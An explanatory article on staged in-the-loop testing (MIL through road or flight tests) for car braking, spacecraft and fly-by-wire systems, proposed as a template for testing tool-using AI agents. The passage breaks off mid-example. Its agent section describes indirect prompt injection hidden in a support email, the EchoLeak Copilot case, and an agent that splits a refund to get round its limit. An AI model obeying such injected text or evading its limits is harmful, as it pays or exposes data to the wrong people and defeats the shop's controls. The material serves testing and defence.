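# Staged in-the-loop testing as a template for deploying AI agents

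## What is in-the-loop testing, and why compare it with testing AI agents?

In-the-loop testing is a family of methods for testing a control system by connecting it to a simulation of the thing it controls. Makers of cars, aircraft and spacecraft use it in stages. The control software first runs in an entirely simulated world. Engineers then replace simulated parts with real ones (the processor, the control unit, the vehicle) until nothing simulated remains. The system must meet stated criteria at each stage before moving to the next.

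AI agents raise a similar problem. They are programs built on language models, and they can send messages, change records and spend money. Developers want to know how an agent will behave before it does any of this for real. Some researchers have already begun to borrow the engineers' testing stages and the names of those stages.

### The control loop

In cruise control, for example, a sensor measures the car's speed. A controller, which is software on a small computer, compares that speed with the one the driver has set and calculates how far to open the throttle. An actuator, here the throttle motor, carries out the command. Engineers call whatever the controller acts on the plant. Here the plant is the car, including its weight and engine, and the hill it is climbing. The car speeds up or slows down, the sensor measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats.

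Engineers call what a test evaluates the system under test. Suppose it is the cruise controller. Engineers could feed it speeds recorded on a real drive and check the commands it outputs. This is an open-loop test because the recorded speeds stay the same whatever the controller does. In a closed-loop test, the commands go to a simulated car, the car responds, and its new speed becomes the controller's next input. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, also distinguishes the two by whether simulated objects respond to the system's actions.

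A toy calculation shows what the recording misses. Write *e* for the target speed minus the actual speed, and suppose that once a second the controller changes the car's speed by *K* times *e*. One second later the error is

*e*(next) = (1 − *K*) × *e*

With *K* = 0.5, a car that is 10 km/h too slow is 5 km/h too slow after one second and 2.5 km/h too slow after two, and it settles at the target speed. With *K* = 2.5, the car is 15 km/h too fast after one second and 22.5 km/h too slow after two, and the swings keep growing. Both controllers look sensible when tested on a recording, because each commands the car to speed up when it is slow and to slow down when it is fast. An open-loop test would expose the bad controller only if the engineer already knew how large each command should be.

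Faults of this kind occur in practice. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that chooses where a small satellite should point. When the team ran it on the flight processor against a simulated spacecraft, they found that it had to issue commands less often, because the spacecraft needed time to settle between manoeuvres. A test with recorded data would probably have hidden the problem, because a recording does not change in response to commands. Yet according to the same paper, traditional spacecraft testing often relies on pre-recorded data.

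### From a model to the real machine

Closed-loop tests on the real machine are slow and expensive, and some are dangerous. Engineers therefore approach them through a sequence of cheaper ones:

- Model-in-the-loop (MIL): a model of the controller runs against a simulated plant.
- Software-in-the-loop (SIL): the real control code takes the model's place, still on an ordinary computer.
- Processor-in-the-loop (PIL): the compiled code runs on the processor it will use in the finished product, while the plant remains a simulation.
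- Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL): engineers wire the finished control unit to a real-time simulation of everything around it.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL): a real vehicle moves, on a track or a test bed, while a computer simulates some or all of what it senses.
- Real operation: the complete machine works on the road, in the air or in orbit.

The list of levels varies a little between fields. Regulation 171 defines MIL, SIL, HIL and VIL but not PIL, whereas *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) lists PIL as one of four levels that developers of software-controlled machines typically use. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), having several levels lets engineers find problems early and balance cost, risk and accuracy. For example, the satellite team did thousands of runs in a simple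 simulation, then ten PIL tests, then eight HIL tests, before moving to orbit.

New UN rules for automated driving require car makers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, and to keep monitoring performance after release (UN News, 2026).

### The template as four rules

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in spacecraft autonomy. Nobody trusts a system that has had little testing, and nobody gives many chances to be tested to a system they do not trust. Staged testing is a way out of this circle. The first tests can do almost no harm, and success in them justifies slightly riskier ones. Leaving aside the details of any one industry, the method comes down to four rules:

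1. Replace simulated parts with real ones a few at a time.
2. Bound the harm that is possible at each stage.
3. Pass a gate before moving on, a gate being a decision point with stated criteria.
4. Repeat earlier tests after a change.

The first rule mostly helps engineers diagnose failures. If a controller worked on a desktop computer and fails on the target processor, the engineer knows where to start looking. If ten parts changed at once, the failure could come from any of them, or from two of them together. Engineers also apply the rule inside the simulation, starting with simple models of each subsystem and putting in more complex ones as they validate the functions.

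The same command can do more harm at later stages, so limiting harm takes careful thought. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) give the example of a delayed message in a robot's software, which corrupts a simulated state at the SIL stage but can reach a powered motor at the HIL stage. They conclude that each hand-off between stages must specify which new assumption is under test and which added controls limit the consequences. Those controls must also be independent of the fault, because a stop command waiting in the same blocked queue as everything else will not stop the motor.

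A system doesn't have to be perfect to pass a gate. In the satellite project's scheme, the algorithm only has to meet basic criteria in the simple simulation before anyone spends money on a better simulation. Regulation 171 recommends a stricter gate, in which the system passes all the track tests before it is checked on public roads. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines under AI control, says a gate should establish that a claim about the system still holds under the added realism and exposure of the next stage. This is not quite the same as a high score in the current stage.

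The fourth rule is needed because a repair produces a system that the earlier tests never covered. Findings from later stages also have to inform the earlier ones. Under the robot framework, physical failures would add new scenarios to the simulation, and problems seen in deployment would trigger regression tests, which repeat tests the system used to pass. Of the works discussed here, this framework comes closest to stating the whole template in one place.

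In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose a method for testing AI agents that act on behalf of customers and companies. They object to the picture of a ladder, insisting that a more physical test is not a more mature one. In their account, a single test may combine a real human planner, a live business system that the agent can only read, a simulated machine and a real robot. For a fully digital service, an all-digital test environment may be the right place to stop. Singh and colleagues add that late stages do not make early ones redundant, since a field trial cannot recover a software timing fault that nobody logged. They also note that a simulation cannot establish how fast a hardware relay responds. Both points seem right, and they are compatible with the four rules, which govern how much exposure a system gets and when, but do not rank one kind of evidence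 above another.

### What a tool-using agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A tool-using agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, and it needs ordinary software around the model to run them. The developer gives the model a description of each tool. The model then writes a request that names a tool and fills in details such as an order number. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request or ends the task. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes this cycle as planning, calling tools, observing results, updating state and deciding what to do next, until the task is complete or the agent reaches an execution limit. Without an effective limit, the agent can keep calling tools indefinitely.

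Failures can have worse consequences in an agent than in a chatbot. Malicious text can make a chatbot give a misleading answer. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the same attack can make an agent run code, send out private data or take an irreversible action. A small error early in a task can also become serious because later steps build on it.

Suppose an online shop uses such an agent to handle refunds. The agent has four tools, which let it read emails sent to the support address, look up orders and customer records, send replies, and issue refunds. It may open any customer's record, because any customer might write in. It may refund up to $100 without staff approval. The refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination account, which is needed because some customers' cards have expired since they paid.

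This agent could do harm in at least three ways. It could pay the wrong person, for instance if two customers share a name or a stranger quotes someone else's order number. It could leak data, for instance by pasting one customer's address into a reply to another. And it could follow instructions hidden in an email. An apparent complaint about a broken kettle might contain a line telling the agent to refund five other orders to a given account. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the agent treats text as a command when it should treat it as information. Qi and colleagues cite a real weakness that combined the last two harms: EchoLeak, since patched, through which a specially crafted email to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

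Any of these harms can occur even when the agent completes its task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a software travel agent that buys its customer a ticket to the right destination but without the required approval. Similarly, the refund agent might settle a complaint quickly and for the right amount but tell the customer something about another person. A test that checks only whether the complaint was closed would count this as a success.

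### Setting the two loops side by side

| Part of the loop | Cruise control | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The speed the driver has set | The shop's instructions and refund policy |
| Sensor | Speed sensor | Incoming emails and the results of look-ups |
| Controller | Control software and the unit it runs on | The model plus the surrounding software |
| Actuator | Throttle motor | Tool calls that change something: a refund, a reply |
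| Plant | The car and the road | Customer accounts, the payment and email services, and the customers |

The comparison has a formal basis, since *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines an agent as a dynamic control system. At each step *t*, the world is in some full state *S*, and the agent receives only a partial observation of it, *O* = Φ(*S*), where Φ is whatever turns the world into the agent's input. For the refund agent, the state includes whether the kettle really arrived broken, but the observation contains only the customer's claim and the order record. A cruise controller has the same limitation on a smaller scale, because its speed sensor does not detect ice on the road.

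Two rows of the table need explanation. Tool calls have two roles, because looking up an order is closer to reading a sensor and issuing a refund is closer to moving a throttle. The controller is the model together with its software. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that anyone testing an agent has to consider the model, the tools and data it can reach, the actions it is authorised to take and the controls that catch unsafe behaviour. So if the shop raises the refund limit from $100 to $500, it has changed the system under test even though the model is the same, and the fourth rule applies.

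The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop tests also applies to AI agents. In an open-loop test, a tester might replay a recorded case in which the order look-up always returns "paid, not refunded". The agent issues a refund, checks the order again, sees no refund and may well issue a second one. In a closed-loop test, the first refund would change the record, so the tester could tell an agent that refunds twice by mistake from one that only acted on a stale answer.

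Agents can also replan and retry, which cruise control cannot, so a single test run contains what *Safe AI Evaluation* calls an adaptive optimisation loop. If the refund tool rejects a request for $300, the agent might hand the case to a member of staff or try three refunds of $100. A tester who halts the run at the first rejection prevents the harm but never learns which the agent would have done. The same work raises the general problem of where to interrupt or constrain the agent without destroying the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The second rule, to bound the harm, is therefore somewhat at odds with the purpose of testing.

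Engineers' terms have nonetheless started to appear in work on AI. Singh and colleagues lay out a pipeline that runs from offline benchmarks through simulation, SIL and HIL to a supervised field trial and continuous monitoring. They use "AI sandbox" for any bounded and monitored test environment in the pipeline, whereas the term usually means an isolated computer environment where software has limited outside access. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise places a software- and hardware-in-the-loop stage between simulation and controlled physical trials. Both pipelines are mainly for physical AI, meaning robots, vehicles and industrial machines controlled by learned models, so the terms keep their original meaning. Wang and colleagues extend the terms to business agents, but their travel and factory cases are designs for experiments, with no results yet. The refund agent has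 no motor or control unit to connect, but testers can replace its simulated order records, payment service and customers with real ones, a few at a time.

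## How does a car's control software get from a computer model to a real vehicle?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) slows or stops a car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Its control loop resembles that of cruise control, with a camera and radar as the sensors and the brakes as the actuator. If the system brakes too late, the car hits the obstacle, and if it brakes for no reason, the car may be hit from behind.

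Development starts from written requirements. In *Automating Automotive Software Development* (2025), for example, the system must signal an emergency when the time to collision (TTC) falls below 1.0 second. In its simplest form this is the distance to the obstacle, *d*, divided by the closing speed, *v*:

TTC = *d* / *v*

A car moving at 20 m/s reaches a stationary van 50 m ahead in 2.5 seconds. Many collision-avoidance systems respond in steps. The one in *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning* first warns the driver, then brakes partially, then fully.

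On the way to the public road, more and more of the loop becomes real, and new faults become visible:

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | Faults it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL | Nothing | Controller, car, sensors, road | Errors in the design logic |
| SIL | The code | Car, sensors, road | Errors made in turning the model into code |
| PIL | The code and its processor | Car, sensors, road | Arithmetic and execution time on the chip |
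| HIL | The finished control unit and its connections | Car, road, usually the sensors | Wiring, message and real-time faults |
| VIL | The whole car | Obstacles and traffic | Behaviour of the brakes, tyres and suspension |
| Proving ground | Car, sensors, track | People and vehicles, with physical dummies | Errors in sensing physical objects |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing | Situations that nobody scripted |

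### Errors in the design

In MIL, engineers usually build the controller as a block diagram in software such as Simulink. They can change the design and rerun the scenarios quickly, so it takes little time and effort to find out that an idea is wrong.

The simple formula for time to collision is one such idea. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous emergency braking optimal coordination control strategy for commercial buses*, corrected it for a 12-metre bus. Suppose the bus follows another vehicle 40 m ahead, both at 80 km/h. The closing speed is zero, so the formula gives an infinite time to collision. Now the vehicle in front brakes at 6 m/s². In the first instant the formula still gives an enormous number, although the bus will hit the other vehicle in less than four seconds unless it brakes. The corrected version includes *a*, the rate at which the closing speed is growing, and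 solves for the time *t*:

*d* = *v* × *t* + ½ × *a* × *t*²

With *d* = 40, *v* = 0 and *a* = 6, *t* is about 3.7 seconds. A simulation in which the vehicle in front brakes would expose the flaw in the simple formula, but tests with only stationary obstacles would not.

MIL doesn't test the code, which may not exist yet, or any physics missing from the model. If the simulated road is always dry, the tests won't show how the bus brakes on ice.

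### Comparing the model with the code

For SIL, engineers have to refine the block diagram and then replace it with code, which a program often generates from the diagram. *How to Use Simulink for ISO 26262 Projects*, an article by Tom Erkkinen published by Simulink's maker, describes two typical refinements: dividing continuous time into steps, and replacing high-precision numbers with shorter ones that suit a small processor. Either change can introduce an error.

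Engineers look for such errors with back-to-back testing, in which they give the same inputs to the model and the code and check that the outputs agree within a tolerance. Suppose the AEB code stores distance in tenths of a metre and speed in tenths of a metre per second. To get the time to collision in hundredths of a second, it multiplies the distance by 100, divides by the speed and drops the remainder. Dropping the remainder lowers the result by less than 0.01 seconds, so the engineers choose that as the tolerance.

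| Distance and closing speed | Model | Code on a desktop computer (SIL) | Code on a 16-bit processor (PIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0 m, 18.3 m/s | 2.732 s | 2.73 s | 2.73 s |
| 65.0 m, 22.2 m/s | 2.928 s | 2.92 s | 2.92 s |
| 70.0 m, 22.2 m/s | 3.153 s | 3.15 s | 0.20 s |

The last result is badly wrong because the code multiplies 700 by 100 to get 70,000, and the largest whole number that fits in 16 bits is 65,535. The processor keeps only what is left after subtracting 65,536, which is 4,464, and dividing that by 222 gives 20 hundredths of a second. The car would brake hard for a vehicle 70 m away. The desktop computer uses longer numbers, so the error appears in PIL but not in SIL. Erkkinen quotes a warning from the car-safety standard ISO 26262 about this difference in bit widths between the test computer and the target.

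The loss of precision is often harmless. *An Algebraic Framework for the Real-Time Solution of Inverse Problems* (2014), which describes a method for reconstructing a curve from a chain of sensors, used SIL and PIL to measure the effect of moving from double to single precision and found it negligible. But Erkkinen points out that small differences can accumulate and grow in a feedback system. Engineers therefore need to compare whole closed-loop runs as well as single calculations.

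The model and the code can agree and both be wrong. Code that accurately reproduces the simple formula for time to collision will pass every back-to-back test but still react late when the vehicle in front brakes.

PIL can also show how long a calculation takes on the chip, but it usually ignores real-time constraints, according to *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis* (Abboush, Bamal and colleagues, 2022). If the simulated car waits for the processor, a calculation that takes 80 milliseconds leads to the same braking as one that takes 10 milliseconds. A real car at 80 km/h travels almost 1.8 m in 80 milliseconds.

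### Why a HIL rig must run in real time

The HIL stage tests the electronic control unit (ECU), the finished computer with its connectors. In an example from *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021), the rig sends a cruise-control unit the car's current speed and the set speed, and the unit returns a target acceleration. An AEB unit would receive distances and speeds and return a braking command. These signals often travel over a CAN bus, the shared wiring that a car's control units use to exchange messages. The rig can therefore reveal a swapped connection, or a speed that one unit sends in km/h and another reads as m/s.

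Test benches labelled HIL vary widely in which parts are real and which are simulated. The rig in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) has a real steering wheel and pedals, while others simulate the driver. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) classifies each element of a test bench separately as simulated, emulated or real. This is more informative than the label HIL alone, because a bench with a real control unit but a crude radar model gives little evidence about sensing.

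The control unit runs on its own clock, so at every step the simulator has to calculate the car's new position and deliver the new sensor values before the unit reads them. If the values arrive 50 milliseconds late at 80 km/h, a stationary obstacle appears about 1.1 m farther away than it is. The unit then brakes late, and the engineers cannot tell whether the controller or the rig is at fault.

The test script also has to react quickly. *Besonderheiten beim Test automobiler Steuerungs- und Regelungssysteme*, a German article by Eckard Bringmann on testing car control systems, gives the example of a test in which a sensor must fail as soon as the engine exceeds a critical speed. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen, so the script has to monitor the engine and react within microseconds for the results to be reproducible.

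Gao and colleagues used a HIL rig to compare two braking strategies for their bus. In one scenario the bus approached a stationary vehicle at 80 km/h from 150 m away. Both strategies started emergency braking after 3.78 seconds. The conventional one, which brakes in two fixed steps, stopped the bus 5.72 m short of the vehicle, and the new one stopped it 8.33 m short. The new strategy also braked more gently, with a peak jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of 9.95 m/s³ instead of 30. The brakes in this test were a mathematical model, so the accuracy of the distances depends on the accuracy of that model.

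### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers can also use a rig for fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce a fault and watch how the system responds. They choose the fault's type, location and timing. They first record a run without faults, called the "golden run", and then compare the faulty run with it.

Abboush and colleagues injected nine types of fault into the signals of a simulated petrol engine. The types included noise, drift, delay, lost messages and a sensor stuck at one value. Several follow from one formula, in which *h* is the healthy signal and *f* the faulty one:

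*f*(*t*) = gain × *h*(*t*) + offset

Suppose the AEB system brakes at a time to collision of 3 seconds and the car approaches a stationary van at 80 km/h. Without a radar fault, braking starts 67 m from the van. With a gain of 1.2 on the distance signal, the radar reports 67 m when the van is 56 m away, so braking starts 11 m too late, though no single reading looks implausible. The engineers want to know whether a safety mechanism detects the fault, for instance by comparing the radar with the camera.

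The engine tests show why it matters when a fault is injected. An offset of 1,800 on the engine-speed sensor stopped the idling engine within a second. When the team made the same sensor stick at zero while the car was moving at about 10 km/h, nothing happened at first. The engine speed jumped to 2,400 rpm only when the car was next in neutral, so a short test would have missed the problem. These results come from one engine model and a prototype control unit, so they demonstrate the method but are weak evidence of how any production car would behave.

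Engineers can also inject faults at the MIL stage, but real-time faults are harder to reproduce there. Adding blocks to a model to imitate a fault takes computing time, which changes the timing of the system they are testing. Abboush and colleagues avoided this by altering the messages on the CAN bus instead of the model. For automated driving, *FaultGene* (2026) extends the method to delayed or dropped sensor data, misaligned sensors and flipped bits in the processors.

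### From the rig to the road

VIL brings in the physical car, but the obstacle remains virtual. *From Code to Road* (2026) mentions two ways to present the obstacle to the car. Engineers can feed it into the software as data, bypassing the sensor, or stimulate the sensor over the air, for example with artificial radar echoes. In *Sim-on-Wheels*, Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) put a self-driving car on a real road and inserted virtual road users into its camera images. Engineers can then test how the car responds when a pedestrian steps out in front of it, without putting a real person in its path.

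Driving a real vehicle is the first test of how the whole vehicle brakes. Gao and colleagues model a bus with compressed-air brakes, in which the pressure takes up to half a second to respond. In half a second, a bus at 80 km/h travels 11 m. On the hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig, engineers assume a value for this delay, but in a moving bus the valves and pipes determine it. Tyre grip and the dip of the vehicle's nose under braking are also real rather than simulated.

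A VIL test still covers only the conditions in which it is run. *Credibility Assessment for Digital Twins in Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Based on Information Entropy*, for example, specifies good, dry asphalt, a constant speed of 5 m/s and a stationary obstacle for a test of emergency braking. VIL tests also provide little evidence about sensing, because a virtual pedestrian is only as hard to recognise as the graphics software makes it.

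On a proving ground, the sensors finally have a physical target to detect. The equipment in *Development of Test Equipment for Pedestrian-Automatic Emergency Braking Based on C-NCAP (2018)* includes a dummy pedestrian, a mechanism that pulls it along and a robot that drives the car. Precise satellite positioning lets engineers repeat the same near-collision with different software. Gao and colleagues drove their bus towards a stationary vehicle in a closed area. It stopped with 11.58 m to spare from 35 km/h but only 0.7 m from 55 km/h, far less than the 8.33 m recorded on the rig from 80 km/h. The team did not report the same case on both, so the rig's error cannot be worked out from these figures. They acknowledge that they did not test on slippery roads or in real traffic.

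Public roads expose software to combinations of events that its testers didn't anticipate. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes one. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to customers in an early-access programme. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. The fault appeared only after one of two chips had woken from a low-power state. The chips then failed to communicate properly, so the image-processing software ran irregularly and miscalculated the speeds of nearby vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes, but recalled 11,704 cars.

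Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault reliably within a day, which suggests that an earlier test could have found it. A HIL rig with both chips might have been enough, but someone would have had to write a test in which one chip goes to sleep and wakes up with other vehicles nearby.

### Hazards with and without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Events below A need only ordinary quality management. Because the level depends on the hazard, one function can have several levels. For example, automatic emergency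 braking (AEB) could brake fully on an empty motorway, or it could fail to brake for a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still press the brake pedal. Engineers rate these hazards separately.

The grade determines how strongly the standard recommends each test method. According to Erkkinen, it "highly recommends" back-to-back testing for ASIL C and D. It also lists three measures of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code:

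- Statement coverage: the tests run every statement.
- Branch coverage: the tests take every branch of every decision.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The standard highly recommends the last two for ASIL D. Suppose AEB brakes only if the time to collision is short and the driver is not already steering away. MC/DC needs three tests: one in which both conditions hold and the car brakes, and two in which a different condition fails each time and the car does not brake. If coverage is too low, engineers must add tests or justify the gap.

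High coverage is limited evidence that code is correct, because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. In the 16-bit example, the first test runs the faulty multiplication, so that line has full statement coverage before anyone tests a distance of 70 m, where the fault appears.

Abboush and colleagues note that ISO 26262 also strongly recommends fault injection. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing in the Context of ISO 26262* (Himmler, Lamberg and Beine, 2012) reports that the standard names HIL as suitable for testing anything from a software unit to an entire virtual vehicle.

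A system can work exactly as its designers intended and still be dangerous. Nothing described so far deals with this problem, which is the subject of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its introduction gives example causes: a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, an algorithm that is not robust to varied conditions, and behaviour that differs from what people expect. These causes matter particularly for systems that use machine learning.

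Tesla's false braking came from a software fault and so belongs under ISO 26262. Suppose instead that a steel plate in the road reflects radar as strongly as a stopped car, and the software classifies it as one. The driver experiences the same sudden braking, but fault injection cannot find the problem because no component has failed. Engineers need to test more varied scenes. ISO therefore has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and the 2022 edition added one on activities after release. Simulation can produce many variations on the steel plate once somebody has thought of it, but real driving is much more useful for finding situations that nobody has thought of.

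### Tying tests to requirements, and running them again

Engineers often draw the process as a V. The left arm runs down from the vehicle's requirements, through the design of its systems, to individual pieces of software. The right arm runs back up through tests of larger and larger assemblies. Each test checks the requirement or design at the same height on the left. For AEB, a unit test near the bottom would check the calculation of time to collision, a HIL test higher up would check that the control unit sends its braking command in time, and a track test at the top would check that the car stops before it reaches the van. Abboush and colleagues place MIL and SIL on the left arm, because they need no physical hardware, and PIL, HIL and VIL on the right.

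Requirements and tests are linked in both directions, so an engineer who changes a requirement can find the tests to repeat, and one who sees a failure can find the requirement at stake. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that automates part of this tracing. It checks each HIL recording against the function's safety requirements and passes on only the recordings that violate one. Each result also has to stay linked to the software version and vehicle condition that produced it, as *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) argues. Without that link, engineers can't tell whether an earlier pass still applies to the current car.

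Bringmann argues that engineers should write each test case once and use it at every stage, because the function being tested stays the same. He considers such reuse a weak point in practice, since most test tools worked on only one platform. *Req2Road* (2026) shows that reuse is possible, at least for a simple function. It generated tests for a system that detects a child left in a car and adjusts the climate control. The tests ran in SIL and then, with minimal changes, in a production car with an instrumented dummy in a child seat.

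Reusable tests matter more now that the software keeps changing after the car is sold. Alexander Ahlert's *The Evolution of Testing in Automotive Development*, a white paper from a simulation company, describes an older process in which most testing came late, after engineers had put the hardware and software together. Modern cars can contain over 100 million lines of code, and manufacturers send updates over the air, so many manufacturers use continuous integration, in which developers merge small changes often and each change triggers automated tests. *A Fully Automated, Deployment-Aware Testing Pipeline for IoT-Based Automotive Applications* (2026) adds that changes to the configuration or environment can also trigger the tests. *Towards Continuous Integration and Continuous Delivery in the Automotive Industry* (2016) had already described a pipeline with tests on the target hardware,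 and concluded that with enough resources a new version could get through it in a day or a night.

Some stages are easier to repeat than others. Ahlert recommends a pyramid, with most test cases in MIL and SIL, fewer on HIL rigs and fewest in vehicles. This makes frequent updates practical, but a small update may get little new track testing. On a Sunday evening, Tesla found the cause of its cars' false braking. It tested the correction overnight and began sending it to customers on Monday morning. That was enough time to confirm that the fault no longer occurred, but it left little time to repeat track tests of everything else the update might have affected.

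## How does an aircraft system get from the laboratory to certified flight?

An airliner manufacturer cannot release new flight-control software as quickly as Tesla released its correction, because a regulator must approve the change before passengers fly with it. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) lists up to eight phases leading to a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design.

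Most new airliners are fly-by-wire. When the pilot moves the stick, it sends an electrical signal to a flight-control computer. The computer combines that signal with the aircraft's measured speed, angle and rotation, and commands hydraulic actuators to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. An aircraft has to keep flying if a controller fails, whereas a car can often stop at the roadside, so engineers do as much testing as they can on the ground.

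### From equations to an iron bird

Engineers first run the control laws, the equations that turn stick movements and sensor readings into commands, in a desktop simulation with a model of the aircraft built on wind-tunnel data. They repeat this for many combinations of speed, altitude, weight and balance, because a law that keeps the aircraft steady in one combination may make it oscillate in another. Test pilots also fly the model in a simulator, and may find the aircraft unpleasant to control even though the equations are stable.

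Next, engineers test the real code on the target computer, looking for the same errors of arithmetic and timing as car makers do. They then add the other computers. An airliner has several flight-control computers, so that one can fail safely, and they exchange data with sensors, displays and the autopilot. In a systems integration laboratory, engineers wire the real units together and connect them to a simulated aircraft. (Aviation engineers often abbreviate the laboratory to SIL, which has nothing to do with software-in-the-loop.)

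Laboratory tests can reveal faults that arise only when units work together. Suppose three computers each measure how fast the aircraft is rolling, and a voting routine rejects any reading more than 1.5 degrees per second away from the other two. If one computer's clock runs 20 milliseconds behind, this makes no difference in steady flight. But in a sharp manoeuvre the roll rate might change by 100 degrees per second in one second, so the late reading is off by 2 degrees per second and the routine rejects a healthy computer. Something similar happened to the AFTI/F-16, an experimental American fighter of the 1980s. On its 44th flight, timing differences and sensor noise made each of its three computers class the others as failed, and the pilot flew home on one of them.

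An iron bird adds the aircraft's machinery to the test. It is a steel frame, often as large as the aircraft, that holds the real actuators, pumps and hydraulic pipes in the positions they have on the aircraft. Jacks or springs push against the actuators to replace the force of the air. A pilot in a mock cockpit flies a simulated aircraft while the real hardware moves.

Desktop models tend to be optimistic about this hardware, because an actuator can only move so fast. If the computer commands a surface to swing back and forth by *A* degrees on each side, *f* times a second, then the highest speed it needs is

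peak rate = 2π × *f* × *A*

With *A* = 10 and one swing every two seconds, the peak is 31 degrees per second, and an actuator with a limit of 40 degrees per second keeps up. At one swing per second, the peak is 63 degrees per second, and the surface lags behind the command. A pilot who feels the lag may move the stick harder, which increases the lag. In 1993, a Gripen fighter crashed at a display in Stockholm after rapid stick movements had driven its control surfaces to their rate limits. The limit drops when several actuators draw on one pump at once. This drop is hard to calculate, but engineers can measure it on an iron bird. They can also shut off a pump or disconnect a computer during a simulated landing, which would be too dangerous to try for the first time in flight.

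### First flight and the flight envelope

Once the computer is in a complete aircraft, engineers shake the airframe to find the frequencies at which it bends. They repeat the test with the flight controls switched on, because the motion sensors may pick up the bending and the computer may then amplify it by moving the control surfaces to correct it. Taxi tests follow, first at walking pace and eventually close to take-off speed, to check steering, brakes and airspeed readings.

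The first flight is deliberately undemanding, at moderate speed and altitude, and the crew often leave the landing gear down for much of it. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvring loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Engineers predict the whole envelope from calculations and laboratory tests, but the test team begins with a small part of it and expands from there.

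Flutter shows how the expansion works. It is a vibration of the wings or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy an aircraft in seconds. Below a certain speed any vibration dies away, and engineers measure how quickly by giving the controls a small jolt and recording the damping. Suppose they get these results:

| Speed | Damping |
|---|---|
| 250 knots | 6.0% |
| 270 knots | 5.2% |
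| 290 knots | 4.1% |

Damping fell by 0.8 points and then by 1.1. If the drops keep growing at that pace, damping will be about 2.7% at 310 knots. A team that requires at least 3% would not fly at that speed. It might try 300 knots, or stop and find out why the calculations were wrong.

Envelope expansion thus puts a small gate after every step. It also makes the laboratory work much less demanding, because the model no longer has to be right about the whole envelope at once, provided that engineers can use each flight to detect signs of trouble in the next.

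Damping changes gradually, which gives engineers warning of a problem, but software often fails without any. No trend preceded the overflow in the emergency-braking code, for example. This is a good reason for regulators to examine how engineers wrote the software as well as how the aircraft flies.

### How the severity of a failure sets the amount of work

ARP4754B, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, sits above the software standard and covers the development process for the whole aircraft. Engineers list each function and work out what would happen if it failed or misbehaved. They then design the system, divide the requirements among its hardware and software, and check that the requirements are right and that the product meets them. The document leaves room for interpretation, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) offers further advice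 on applying parts of it.

The worst effect of a failure determines the development assurance level, which The Air Current, a trade publication, defines as the rigour that a function or item requires. For software, the standard DO-178C turns the level into a list of objectives:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
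| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The flight-control computer's main software is normally level A, while the software that plays films for passengers may be level E. Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but someone other than the author has to check 30 of them at level A, compared with 18 at level B. The number of objectives rises sharply from level D to level C. At level D, engineers test the software against its high-level requirements but need not show how thoroughly the tests exercised the code.

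A system's design can lower the level required for one of its parts. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, ARP4754B allows a company to develop both at level B, or one at level A and the other at level C. The company must then show that the two functions are independent, with no shared requirement or component that could make them fail together.

Process gets this much attention because regulators want a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, and no test programme is long enough to demonstrate that directly.

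### Coverage of the requirements and of the code

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing and press the aircraft onto its wheels. They must not rise in the air. Suppose the requirement is that they rise if the pilots have armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are turning fast:

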